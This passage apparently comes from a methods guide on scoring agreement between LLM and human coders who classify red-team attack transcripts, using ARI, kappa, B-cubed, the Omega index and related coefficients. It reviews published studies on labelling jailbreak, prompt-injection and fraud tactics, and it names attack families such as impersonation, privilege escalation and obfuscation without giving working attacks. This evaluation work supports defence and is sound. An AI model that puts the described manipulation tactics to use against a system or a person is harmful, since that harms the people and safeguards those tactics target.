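Observed agreement is 75/105 = 0.714. Chance agreement, calculated from each observer's own proportions, is (30/105)² + (75/105)² = 0.592, and kappa is (0.714 − 0.592) / (1 − 0.592) = 0.30. This matches the ARI because kappa on the pair table always equals the ARI, as Warrens (2008) proved in *On the Equivalence of Cohen's Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index*.

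This helps explain some of the ARI's behavior. As the number of groups grows, "together" becomes the rare category. If two coders each randomly divide a large set of transcripts into ten equal groups, they will agree on about 82% of the pairs, because most pairs are apart in both partitions. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, find that the unadjusted Rand index usually falls between 0.70 and 1 for this reason. Readers can therefore learn very little from a Rand index of 0.85 reported without the adjusted figure.

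Pairs are also far from independent. Each child belongs to 14 of the 105 pairs, and moving one child changes several pairs at once, so the usual standard error for kappa doesn't apply. (A bootstrap for the ARI has to resample transcripts, not pairs.)

Readers also can't judge an ARI by the bands people use for kappa. Suppose two coders have the same categories in mind, the categories are equally common, and the disagreements are spread evenly. In a large set of transcripts, the ARI is then the square of the kappa the coders would have got with a shared codebook. A kappa of 0.80 corresponds to an ARI of 0.64, and a kappa of 0.60 to an ARI of 0.36. A mediocre-looking ARI may therefore come from coders who would have agreed rather well with a codebook.

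### Matching the groups one to one

A more intuitive approach is to match each observer's groups to the other's and then compare labels as before. In the children's table, the best match is A with X, B with Z and C with Y. With this matching, the observers agree on 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 of the 15 children. Every group has five members, so chance agreement is 1/3, and kappa is (11/15 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.60.

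This is twice the ARI for the same data, partly because it is inflated. Three groups can be matched with three others in six ways, which in this table give 11, 6, 6, 3, 2 and 2 children in agreement. The average is 5, which is also the chance agreement used to calculate kappa. But the analyst looked at the table and picked the best match, which would have beaten the average even if the observers had sorted the children at random.

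Going through every possible table with groups of five shows how large this advantage is. If the children are assigned to groups at random, the best match covers 7.6 children on average and never fewer than 6. The average kappa after matching is therefore 0.26, when it should be 0. Using 7.6 instead of 5 as the chance level lowers the observers' score from 0.60 to (11 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) = 0.46. Random assignment reaches 11 or more only about 1.7% of the time, so the observers' agreement is real, but 0.60 overstates it. An analyst can avoid the problem by matching groups only by their names and descriptions, before seeing which transcripts they share.

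Even the corrected matching score of 0.46 is well above the ARI of 0.30, because the two coefficients measure different things. Matching measures how often the observers place a child in the same group, once we have translated one observer's groups into the other's. The ARI measures their agreement on whether two children belong together. Agreement on pairs is harder to reach, because one misplaced child is enough to make the observers disagree about a pair.

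Either question can matter to a red team. A team counting how many attacks used each method needs to know whether the LLM's "role-play" group contains the transcripts a person would have called role-play, and matching comes closer to measuring that. The pair question better fits the needs of an engineer who has one worrying transcript and wants to see others like it.

One-to-one matching has a worse problem when the numbers of groups differ. If one coder has nine groups and another has twenty-four, at most nine pairs can be matched, and every transcript in the other fifteen groups counts as a disagreement, however sensible those groups are. In a 2004 article, Steinley argues against using classification rates of this kind to validate clusters and shows how several other indices relate to the ARI. Some analysts instead use purity, which lets several LLM groups match the same human group, but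 an LLM that put every transcript in its own group would have perfect purity.

### Splitting, merging and mixing

LLMs and people often group the same material at different levels of detail, so it is important to know how splitting one coder's groups affects a coefficient. Suppose a human coder sorts 40 transcripts into 20 cases of role-play and 20 of persuasion. The LLM splits role-play into 10 transcripts with a fictional character and 10 with an invented world, and splits persuasion into 10 emotional appeals and 10 claims of authority. The human put 380 of the 780 possible pairs in the same group, and the LLM put 180 of those 380 together and no others. The ARI is 0.48, even though the LLM never mixed role-play with persuasion.

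Two other LLMs would get the same score. The first is compared with a human coder who made the four finer groups, and it merges those groups into two. The second is compared with a human coder who made two groups of 20. It also makes two groups of 20, but puts three role-play transcripts under persuasion and three persuasion transcripts under role-play.

| | Split: 2 human groups, 4 LLM groups | Merge: 4 human groups, 2 LLM groups | Mix: 2 groups each, 6 transcripts misplaced |
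|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Wallace: human's pairs that the LLM also joined | 0.47 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Wallace: LLM's pairs that the human also joined | 1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Homogeneity | 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Completeness | 0.50 | 1 | 0.39 |
| V-measure | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| B-cubed precision | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B-cubed recall | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
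| Best one-to-one match | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

A single ARI can't distinguish these three LLMs, although their groupings need quite different repairs. Someone can fix the split in a minute by combining some groups. The merge loses a distinction that someone would have to recover by rereading the transcripts. In the mix, the groups are right, but six unidentified transcripts are in the wrong ones.

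The Wallace indices, which David Wallace proposed in 1983, distinguish splits from merges by dividing T, the number of pairs that both coders joined, by each coder's own total of joined pairs. T/P, the share of the human's pairs that the LLM also joined, falls when the LLM splits a human group but not when it merges whole groups. T/Q, the share of the LLM's pairs that the human also joined, does the reverse. *Comparing Two Partitions of Non-Equal Sets of Units* (Cugmas and Ferligoj, 2018) applies this asymmetry to research teams observed at two points in time. A team that breaks up has become less stable, but two teams that merge may have begun to collaborate, so only splits should lower the score.

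Each Wallace index also has a chance-corrected version, and Warrens and van der Hoef note that the ARI is the harmonic mean of these two corrected indices. In the split, the corrected values are 0.32 and 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so an LLM that made no real mistakes gets an ARI of only 0.48.

Homogeneity and completeness describe the same contrast with entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find a transcript's group. In the split, finding the human group takes one question and finding the LLM group takes two. Homogeneity is the share of the uncertainty about the human group that knowing the LLM group removes. Here it removes all of it, so homogeneity is 1. Completeness is the share of the uncertainty about the LLM group that knowing the human group removes. One of the two questions remains, so completeness is 0.5. The V-measure, which Andrew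 Rosenberg and Julia Hirschberg introduced in 2007, is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness.

B-cubed comes from research on coreference, where the task is to group the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. It scores each transcript separately. Precision is the share of the transcript's LLM group that is also in its human group, and recall is the share of its human group that is also in its LLM group. Both scores are then averaged over all transcripts. Splitting a human group lowers recall, merging human groups lowers precision, and mixing lowers both.

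Neither the V-measure nor B-cubed corrects for chance agreement. If an LLM put each of the 40 transcripts in its own group, the ARI would be 0, but homogeneity would be 1 and the V-measure 0.32. An LLM that makes many small groups can therefore score fairly well on the V-measure even when its grouping matches the human coders' no better than chance.

Adjusted mutual information fixes this. Mutual information measures how much knowing one partition reduces uncertainty about the other. The adjusted version subtracts the amount expected from random dealing, then divides by the maximum mutual information minus that same amount. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) shows that the maximum has several accepted definitions. In the split, adjusted mutual information is 0.65 if the maximum is the average of the two entropies, 0.49 if it is the larger entropy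 and 1 if it is the smaller. Because the choice can double the result, a paper that reports this coefficient needs to state which maximum it used. The table uses the average.

Splitting can lower the ARI much further than it does in this example. If the 27 strategies in the 2026 competition on attacks against AI agents had been equally common, and k-means had split each one into 37 clusters of equal size without mixing strategies, the ARI between the clusters and the strategies would be 0.05. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that the clustering had failed, even though the only remaining work was to sort the 999 small clusters into larger groups.

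*Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026) describes a hierarchical ARI for cases like this. It replaces (P + Q)/2 in the formula with the smaller of P and Q, which is the most pairs that the two coders could both have joined. It equals 1 whenever one partition only subdivides the other, so the split and the merge both score 1, while the mix stays at 0.48. This is useful if a difference in detail is harmless, but an LLM that joins two transcripts correctly and leaves every other transcript on its own also scores 1. The hierarchical version therefore makes sense only alongside the ordinary ARI or the numbers of groups.

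### Large groups dominate

A group's influence on the ARI rises roughly with the square of its size, because the ARI is computed over pairs of transcripts. A group of 20 transcripts contains 190 pairs, while a group of 8 contains 28.

Warrens and van der Hoef illustrate this with 56 objects in two groups of 20 and two groups of 8. The ARI is 0.90 when two partitions agree perfectly on the large groups and completely mix up the small ones, but 0.36 when they agree perfectly on the small groups and mix up the large ones. The partitions agree on two of the four groups in both cases, but the large groups contain 71% of the objects and 87% of the pairs that each partition puts in the same group.

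They also give a real example with 336 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*. The proteins belong to eight known classes, and k-means sorted them into four clusters, for an ARI of 0.73. Two classes, with 143 and 77 members, supply 86% of the weight in the part of the ARI that reflects how well the clusters keep the known classes together. K-means also split up two classes that have only two proteins each, but this had almost no effect on the ARI.

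Attack transcripts can be more lopsided than that. In the set of 248 machine-written attacks, the 214 that use the most common tactic make 22,791 pairs, while the other 34 would make only 561 even if they all shared one group. At least 97% of the joined pairs therefore come from the dominant tactic. Another coder could keep that group intact, regroup the other 34 attacks at random and still get an ARI close to 1. If the red team ran the clustering to discover unusual methods, the ARI would almost entirely measure agreement on the method it already knew.

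The remedy is to score each group separately. For each human group, Warrens and van der Hoef calculate the share of its pairs that are also together in the other partition, again corrected for chance. In the 56-object example where the small groups are mixed up, this gives 1 for the large groups and 0.20 for the small ones. The ARI is a weighted average of such values over the groups of both partitions, so reporting them separately loses no information. Groups don't need to be matched across partitions either, because the values depend only on whether a group's members stayed together. However, a group of two or three transcripts has very few pairs, so moving a single transcript can change its value from 0 to 1.

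B-cubed is less extreme than the ARI because it gives every transcript the same weight. In the first version of the 56-object example, B-cubed precision and recall are both 0.86 and the ARI is 0.90. In the second version, precision and recall are both 0.64 and the ARI is 0.36. A group that holds 5% of the transcripts contributes only 5% of the B-cubed score, so the score still shows little about rare methods.

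### What counts as random

The expected 62.14 pairs in the children's example came from randomly assigning the children to groups of the sizes the observers had used, which is called the permutation model. Gates and Ahn point out that almost no study justifies this choice, and that many clustering methods don't fix group sizes. In k-means, for example, the analyst fixes only the number of groups. When Gates and Ahn ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 handwritten digits, nearly every run produced a different set of sizes.

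They work out two alternatives. One treats every partition with the observed number of groups as equally likely, whatever the sizes of the groups. The other treats every possible partition as equally likely, from a single group to one group per item. If one partition is a reference, they also recommend a one-sided version, in which the reference stays as it is and only the other partition is random. Their formulas give these values for the 15 children, who agree on 75 of 105 pairs throughout:

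| What is random | Expected agreement, in pairs | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership only; group sizes stay fixed | 62.1 | 0.30 |
| Membership and sizes; both observers make three groups | 58.4 | 0.36 |
| The same, but Observer 1 is the reference | 60.1 | 0.33 |
| Everything, including the number of groups | 80.0 | −0.20 |

The last value looks absurd for two observers who agree to some extent. It arises because most partitions of 15 children have many small groups, with an average of between six and seven groups per partition. Two such partitions put most pairs of children in different groups, so they agree about most pairs. By comparison, the Rand index of two observers who both chose three groups of five is unremarkable. Gates and Ahn call this an extreme case and suggest that a model based on the numbers of groups a method actually produces could be better.

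The choice of random model can reverse a conclusion. Gates and Ahn clustered tissue samples from 35 studies of gene expression in cancer and compared the clusters with the known tissue types. In seven studies, the clusters matched the known types better than chance under the permutation model but worse than chance under the one-sided model with a fixed number of groups. In three studies, the opposite was true.

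For an LLM pipeline that ends in k-means, their advice points to the one-sided model with a fixed number of groups, provided that the human partition is the reference. That model fits less well when the LLM decides how many groups to make, and it does not fit human coders who were free to do the same. The permutation model doesn't describe their behaviour accurately either, but nearly all published ARIs use it, so its results can be compared with other published figures. If the conclusion depends on whether agreement is better than chance, researchers should check that it holds under a different model.

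A chance-corrected index may not average 0 under a custom random model. Lippitt and colleagues treat kappa and the ARI as results of the same correction for chance, and examine when the corrected index does average 0. It does if the model takes nothing from the data, or if it takes some property from the data and holds it fixed, as the permutation model does with group sizes. If the model estimates a property from the data and then lets it vary, the average may not be 0. They construct an index that can never rise above 0 after such an adjustment. A model that estimated typical group sizes from the LLM's output and then drew new sizes at random could have this problem, so its designer would have to check the average by simulation.

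### Transcripts without a group

Some clustering algorithms leave outlying transcripts ungrouped, and human coders sometimes decide that a transcript fits nowhere. A partition requires every transcript to belong to a group, so the analyst must decide how to handle these transcripts. That decision can affect the measured agreement more than the choice of coefficient does.

In another example with the same 20 role-play and 20 persuasion transcripts, the LLM puts 10 role-play transcripts in one group and 10 persuasion transcripts in another, and leaves the other 20 ungrouped. The ARI is 1 if the analyst drops those 20, 0.23 if the analyst keeps them as one leftover group, and 0.24 if the analyst counts each as its own group. The ARI of 1 is accurate for the transcripts that the LLM grouped, but it doesn't show that the LLM grouped only half of the 40.

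Treating the leftovers as a group also overstates the LLM's agreement with the human. Ten of the ungrouped transcripts are role-play, which the human put in one group, so their 45 pairs count as agreement even though the LLM didn't group them. Cugmas and Ferligoj deal with this in their research on teams, where some people leave between the two observations and others arrive. They add an extra group for the missing people to keep the totals right, but don't count pairs within it as agreement. In the example, the share of the human's pairs that the LLM also joined is 180/380 = 0.47 if the leftovers are an ordinary group and 90/380 = 0.24 with the modified index.

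This applies to transcripts that a coder read but could not place. If a human coder ran out of time, they made no judgement about the unread transcripts, and the comparison should include only the transcripts that both coders read.

### Transcripts in several groups

Attackers combine methods, so a coder may want to put one transcript in two groups. The simplest response is to keep only the dominant method and calculate the ARI as usual, but this discards information that the coders recorded. *Adjusted Concordance Index* (Amodio, d'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2015) repeats a warning from earlier work that quite different overlapping structures can collapse into the same partition. Two coders who grouped the transcripts differently might then appear to agree perfectly.

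The Omega index, which Linda Collins and Clyde Dent proposed in 1988, extends the ARI to overlapping groups. For each pair of transcripts, each coder has a count of the groups that contain both. The coders agree about the pair if their counts are equal. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each coder produces a count of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If no groups overlap, the only possible counts are 0 and 1, and the Omega index equals the ARI.

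Suppose Coder 1 puts transcripts 1 to 4 in one group and 4 to 6 in another, so transcript 4 belongs to both. Coder 2 does the same but also puts transcript 3 in both. The coders then differ on three of the 15 pairs of transcripts. Transcript 3 shares a group with 5 and with 6 only for Coder 2, and it shares one group with transcript 4 for Coder 1 but two for Coder 2. The coders agree on the other 12 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Coder 1 has six pairs with no shared group and nine with one. Coder 2 has four pairs with none, ten with one and one with two. Chance agreement is (6 × 4 + 9 × 10) / 15² = 0.51, and the Omega index is (0.80 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.59.

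The index gives no partial credit. Both coders grouped transcripts 3 and 4 together, but the pair shared one group for one coder and two for the other, so it counts as a complete disagreement. Such near misses will be common when transcripts have many labels, as in the 2026 competition.

Fuzzy Rand indices give partial credit. Each coder assigns a transcript degrees of membership that add up to 1, such as 0.7 role-play and 0.3 persuasion. In the version that Amodio and colleagues build on, the similarity between two transcripts ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how closely their memberships match. Agreement on a pair is 1 minus the difference between the two coders' similarity values, and the index is the average over all pairs. In several earlier versions, a partition compared with itself can score below 1.

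Amodio and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the pair similarities and recalculating the index. In 1,000 simulated datasets without overlap, the average difference between the corrected index and the ARI was practically zero. For the six transcripts above, a transcript placed in two groups is counted as half a member of each. The average agreement is then 0.83 and the expected value is 0.59. The corrected index is also 0.59, which matches the Omega index to two decimals.

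The two indices will usually differ more than this, because they represent different judgements. A human coder who puts a transcript under both role-play and persuasion normally means that both are fully present. Recording this as two halves makes role-play count for less than it would in a transcript with no persuasion, even if the attacker used just as much of it. Degrees of membership better suit clustering software that reports how close a transcript is to each group's centre. Comparing people and software directly requires converting one form into the other, and the conversion rule (for instance, counting any membership above 0.3 as a full label) will also change the agreement figure.

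## Studies that compare LLM and human labels on a shared category list

When coders share a category list, a researcher can have an LLM and two people label the same transcripts separately, then calculate how well each pair agrees. Few such comparisons have been published for attack methods, partly because labelled transcripts are scarce. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) reports that relatively few public datasets label the techniques used in multi-turn attacks. It adds that Anthropic tagged the techniques in its 2022 red-teaming data but never released the tags. Some of the evidence therefore comes from related material, such as fraud reports, where researchers have measured a human baseline.

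### Method labels without a second coder

Giarrusso and colleagues collected their own transcripts in a red-teaming challenge at Sapienza University of Rome. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacker prompts each, and 185 of the attacks succeeded.

The team labelled the conversations by hand with a three-level taxonomy. The top level has seven families of methods: impersonation and fictional scenarios, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. Each family contains techniques, and some techniques have subtypes. Most conversations received several labels.

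In the version published in 2026, Giarrusso and colleagues don't say how many people did the labelling. They report no independent double coding and no agreement coefficient, so the reliability of the human labels is unknown. It may not be high, since some categories overlap. For example, the team notes that one technique in the goal-conflict family also resembles the cognitive-overload family.

They then tested GPT-5 on 91 of the successful conversations, with and without the taxonomy in its prompt. They left out attacks on the system's own instructions and restrictions because they considered malicious intent too subjective to judge in those cases.

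In the first test, GPT-5 read only the user's turns and judged whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attempts it had previously missed and missed 2 it had previously caught. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But all 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have made GPT-5 better at recognising attacks, or only more likely to answer "jailbreak" for any conversation.

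The second test is closer to coding attack methods. GPT-5 read the whole conversation except the model's final reply and named the techniques. Its average recall, the share of the human labels that it found, was low at every level:

| Level of the taxonomy | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Technique | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Sub-technique | 0.17 | 0.23 |

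Impersonation accounts for 105 of the 311 family labels in the full set of 185 successful attacks, so a coder who labeled every attack only "impersonation" would find about a third of the labels. This comparison is rough because the 91 tested conversations may have a different mix of labels and the result depends on how recall is averaged, but a recall of 0.26 is clearly poor.

The low recall may not reflect mistakes by GPT-5, however. The human labels cover every technique in a conversation, while GPT-5 was told to name only those likely to make the model comply in the next turn. If an attacker used four techniques and only one was likely to make the model comply, GPT-5 could follow its instructions perfectly and still get a recall of 0.25. The figures without the taxonomy also depend on how the team matched GPT-5's own wording to the nearest category. No second person labelled the conversations,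 so we don't know what recall a human coder would have reached.

*AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection (instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads), gives its LLM coder a task that fits the labels better. The LLM receives a definition of every category in its prompt and must list every sub-technique present in the text, with a verbatim quotation as evidence for each. A single LLM call identified sub-techniques with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 against a reference set. These scores measure agreement with humans only if people made the reference labels without seeing the LLM's.

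In *AutoPI*, 97% of the quotations appeared word for word in the text, so a reader can quickly find the passage behind a label and judge whether it supports the label. Another check used 132 successful attacks that software had generated, each from a chosen sub-technique. The LLM's labels included that sub-technique in 73% of cases and its broad class in 85%. In the remaining cases, the LLM may have missed the method, or the text may not have contained it.

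### Six LLMs and two experts

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) used six fairly small open LLMs to sort harmful prompts into 14 categories of cyberattack, such as malware, phishing and keylogging, and took the majority label for each prompt. Two expert annotators then labelled a sample of these prompts, reported as 300 prompts. Half had received the same label from five or six of the LLMs, and half from only three.

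These categories describe the harm an attack aims to cause, not the method it uses, so the audit is evidence only about harm labels. Agreement on attack methods could be higher or lower.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First expert and second expert | 72.6% |
| LLM label and first expert | 54.2% |
| LLM label and second expert | 64.8% |
| LLM label and both experts, where the experts agreed | 71.1% |

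These percentages are not corrected for chance. The LLM's labels agreed with each expert's less often than the experts' labels agreed with each other, so by this measure the LLM was a worse coder than either expert.

The last figure is higher mainly because it excludes prompts on which the experts disagreed, where the LLM label could match at most one expert. The percentages imply that on those prompts, the LLM label matched the second expert about 48% of the time and the first only about 9%. The first expert may have understood some categories differently from everyone else.

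Hossain and colleagues conclude that unanimous LLM votes are a reliable proxy for expert judgement. To support this, they would need to show that the LLM label matched the experts' label more often when five or six LLMs agreed than when only three did. They sampled both kinds of prompt but never report the results separately. The 71.1% match rate comes from prompts on which the experts agreed with each other, regardless of how the LLMs voted. The paper uses "high-confidence" for both expert agreement and LLM agreement, which may be how the two became confused. Even if the figure did describe unanimous votes, more than one in four LLM labels would differ from the experts'.

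The results by category are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion:

| Category | Six LLMs with each other (Fleiss' kappa) | Experts with each other | LLM label with experts, where they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keylogging | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
| Phishing | 0.68 | 70.5% | 100% |
| Remote code execution | 0.65 | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| USB-based attack | 0.65 | 97.2% | 0% |
| Social engineering | 0.60 | 29.5% | 38.5% |
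| Exploit kit delivery | 0.48 | 86.7% | 35.9% |
| Malware | 0.37 | 55.6% | 88.0% |

The LLMs agreed with each other least on malware, yet their majority label matched the experts' label in 88% of the malware cases where the experts agreed. For USB-based attacks, the experts agreed with each other on 97.2% of the prompts, but the LLM label never matched either expert's. Random mistakes would have produced at least an occasional match, so the experts and the LLMs more likely applied different rules, for instance about whether malware on a USB stick belongs under "malware" or "USB-based attack". One sentence in the codebook could probably settle that, but the problem is not visible in the overall figure of 71.1%.

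The smallest numbers of prompts that could produce the percentages in the full category table add up to at least 325, so either the sample was larger than 300 or some prompts count towards more than one category. This doesn't explain the zero for USB-based attacks, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in the table.

*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a dataset of scam phone calls, also relies on agreement between LLMs. Claude and GPT-4o separately labelled each of the scammer's utterances with a tactic and reached a kappa of 0.94. This figure can't replace a comparison with human coders because, as the USB result shows, LLMs can agree with each other on a label that no human coder would choose.

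### Why the overall kappa was 0.053

Hossain and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa values for the six LLMs that range from 0.37 to 0.80 across categories, but an overall kappa of 0.053. The overall figure looks impossible, because an ordinary overall Fleiss' kappa is a weighted average of the category values, and the lowest listed value is 0.37.

The numbers probably come from two different calculations. The paper describes a binary version of kappa that recodes each LLM's vote as "agrees with the majority label" or "disagrees with the majority label". This recoding discards the categories, so a vote for phishing on a phishing prompt and a vote for malware on a malware prompt both become "agrees".

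Suppose six LLMs label a set of prompts spread evenly over five categories, and five of the six choose the majority label every time. With the original categories, 10 of the 15 pairs of LLMs agree on each prompt, so observed agreement is 0.67. If the dissenting votes are also spread evenly, chance agreement is 0.20 and kappa is 0.58. The recoding doesn't change how any LLM voted, and observed agreement is still 0.67. But five sixths of all votes are now "agrees", so chance agreement rises to (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.72 and kappa falls to −0.20.

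The recoded kappa measures whether some prompts get more dissent than others. It gives very little information about whether the LLMs can distinguish phishing from malware, and a value near 0 is unsurprising.

The kappa values for individual categories fit the usual calculation, which compares one category with all the others combined. For a rare category, this kappa is close to the probability that a second LLM chooses the category when the first has. If a category appears on only one prompt and gets five of the six votes, that probability is 4/5, or 0.80. Backdoor implantation and password cracking both have a kappa of 0.7991 and an agreement rate of five sixths, which is what one such prompt would produce in a set of about 190. The paper calls this agreement "substantial", but each value may come from a single prompt.

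The 0.053 and the highest category values are therefore both poor evidence of how much the LLMs agreed. An ordinary Fleiss' kappa over all the original categories, reported with the number of prompts in each, would have been much more informative.

### Persuasion tactics in fraud reports

*Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (Wen, Ogot and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison between an LLM and human coders. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5 to code 10,994 reports of online fraud from public sources. For each report, the LLM answered 11 questions about manipulation tactics with yes, no or unknown. Several of these tactics also appear in attacks on AI models, including flattery, urgency and false claims of authority.

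Two of the authors, both trained in digital forensics, independently coded 228 of the reports. The sample covered all seven types of fraud and included extra cases of the rarer ones. The study reports Cohen's kappa for each question:

| Tactic | Human–human kappa | LLM–human kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Escalating demands after a first payment | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Promises of unrealistic returns | 0.75 | 0.73 |
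| Fabricated evidence of legitimacy | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Breaking off contact after payment | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Fear | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Social proof | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Moving to a private channel | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Urgency | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Reciprocity | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Liking | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, the LLM agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement on reciprocity was low in both cases, at 0.42 between the LLM and the humans and 0.49 between the two humans. Across the 11 tactics, the two columns of agreement scores have a correlation of 0.84, so the LLM mostly disagreed more with the humans on tactics where they also disagreed more with each other.

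The small differences between the columns mean little because liking and reciprocity each had fewer than 30 positive cases. If each coder had marked 25 of the 228 reports, a kappa of 0.48 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.68. Wen and colleagues don't specify whether the LLM–human figure averages the LLM's agreement with each annotator or measures its agreement with labels the two annotators had settled together. If they used settled labels, those were somewhat easier for the LLM to match than one annotator's labels were for the other.

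Wen and colleagues gave the coders unusually clear instructions, with rules for separating tactics that are easy to confuse. For example, if a fake investment platform freezes a victim's money and demands a fee to release it, that counts as an escalating demand. If the platform also threatens legal action, it counts as fear. The LLM had to give a short rationale for every yes so the team could check what evidence it had used.

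The validity of the labels is less certain. The LLM found liking, meaning flattery or emotional bonding, in only 4.9% of the romance scams, even though these scams rely almost entirely on emotional bonding. Wen and colleagues think the main reasons are that victims leave out such details and that the coding rules accept only explicit evidence, but they acknowledge that the LLM may also miss subtle cues. Human coders who apply the same rules to the same incomplete reports would miss many of the same cases.

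This is less of a problem with attack transcripts, because they contain the attacker's own words. But they also leave more interpretation to the coder. A fraud victim has usually worked out that someone deceived them and describes the deception in a few paragraphs, while a coder reading the customs officer transcript has to recognise the escalation when it still looks like small talk about airports. The fraud result is encouraging for coding persuasion, but it doesn't justify assuming the same kappa for long conversations.

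### When LLM coding failed

Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*. They studied 263 comments in which computer science students explained why they thought a piece of code was or wasn't vulnerable. Four people divided the comments among themselves and marked each one for a set of codes, such as whether it mentioned a variable, a line number or a possible exploit. The researchers then tested an LLM on nine of these codes by having it replace one annotator at a time.

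The LLMs received progressively more help. The first prompt gave only the names of the codes, and later ones added definitions, the other annotators' labels and pairs of similar comments with opposite labels. The researchers also left out the comments on which the humans had disagreed, which made the task easier. These are the kappas for some of the codes with the fullest prompt:

| Code | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
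|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a variable or method | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mentions a line number | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Found no vulnerability | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Unclear answer | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average of all nine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The human average was 0.97. GPT-5 and Claude were still right about 74% of the time, because most codes are absent from most comments. With one of the prompts, GPT-5 marked every comment as mentioning a variable or method, which gives a kappa of 0.

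A stronger LLM does not explain why the fraud study succeeded and the security study failed, since Wen and colleagues used one of Anthropic's smaller models on the fraud reports, while GPT-5 had the lowest average in the security study. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies measured human agreement. In the fraud study, two people coded without seeing each other's answers. In the security study, a reviewer looked at the first annotator's codes and marked agreement or conflict. Accepting a reasonable label is much easier than arriving at it independently, so the security study's 0.97 is not a human baseline in the sense used here. Two independent coders might have scored far lower. Qwen3-Max's 0.60 is close to the 0.68 that the humans reached on fraud reports, although the texts and codes are too different for a direct comparison.

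Even so, the averages for GPT-5 and Claude would be poor beside almost any human baseline. The task format may have hurt their performance. Wen and colleagues gave their LLM one report at a time, while Camporese and colleagues gave each LLM a spreadsheet of comments and asked it to fill in the empty cells. Camporese and colleagues rejected several other LLMs that returned the wrong number of rows, but this check would miss an LLM that skipped one comment and added an extra row further down, which would attach every label in between to the wrong comment. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but giving the LLM one comment per prompt would rule it out.

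Some of the codes were also confusing. The example of a comment that "mentions a line number" begins "In this line" and contains no number. An LLM that took the code's name literally would get that comment wrong. None of the four LLMs scored above 0.57 on this code, even though it sounds almost mechanical to apply. The human annotators had met to discuss their codes and probably knew what they meant by it.

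However, better instructions helped only a little. Averaged over the four LLMs, adding definitions raised kappa from 0.37 to 0.42, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other annotators' labels lowered it to 0.35, and the contrasting examples brought it back to 0.42. Some mistakes had no obvious cause. For example, DeepSeek found a relevant keyword in "I am not very sure it is a vulnerable line" but not in "I don't think any of the lines are vulnerable".

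The two studies don't isolate a cause because they differ in the texts, the codes, the LLMs, the format and the way the human coders worked, and only the security study varied any of these on purpose. Most plausibly, the spreadsheet format and the loosely named codes caused much of the failure, and the reviewed human labels make it look worse than it was. Running the security comments again one at a time, with two people coding them independently, would be a fairly easy way to test this.

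Human coders often work with more than the written codebook. They ask questions, and the answers become rules that an LLM lacks unless someone adds them to the prompt. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) used a GPT-4o-mini prompt that included frequently asked questions and the clarifications that the researchers had exchanged with their human annotators. This gives the LLM and the humans much the same instructions, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to come from how they read the conversations.

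### Which categories are hard

Within a study, agreement often varies more between categories than between the LLM and the humans. In the fraud reports, LLM–human kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.84 across categories, while the averages for the LLM and the humans differed by 0.01. A red team that mostly cares about claims of authority could be fairly comfortable with that LLM coder, but a team interested in reciprocity would learn very little from the average.

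LLMs seem to match human coders more easily on tactics that are stated explicitly. Any coder can point to the sentence in which a fraudster claims to be from the police, whereas labelling reciprocity requires deciding that a small gift was meant to create an obligation. In the security comments, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max were good at recognising that a student had found no vulnerability and much worse at deciding whether an answer was unclear. Similarly, an LLM might match people well on obfuscation, which is visible in the text, and less well on slow escalation, which depends on how the turns relate to each other. None of these studies measured agreement on those two tactics directly.

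But the experts and the LLMs disagreed completely on "USB-based attack", which sounds like a very concrete category, so explicitness can't explain every difference. Problems like this come from the category list, and double-coding a few examples should reveal them before anyone labels thousands of transcripts.

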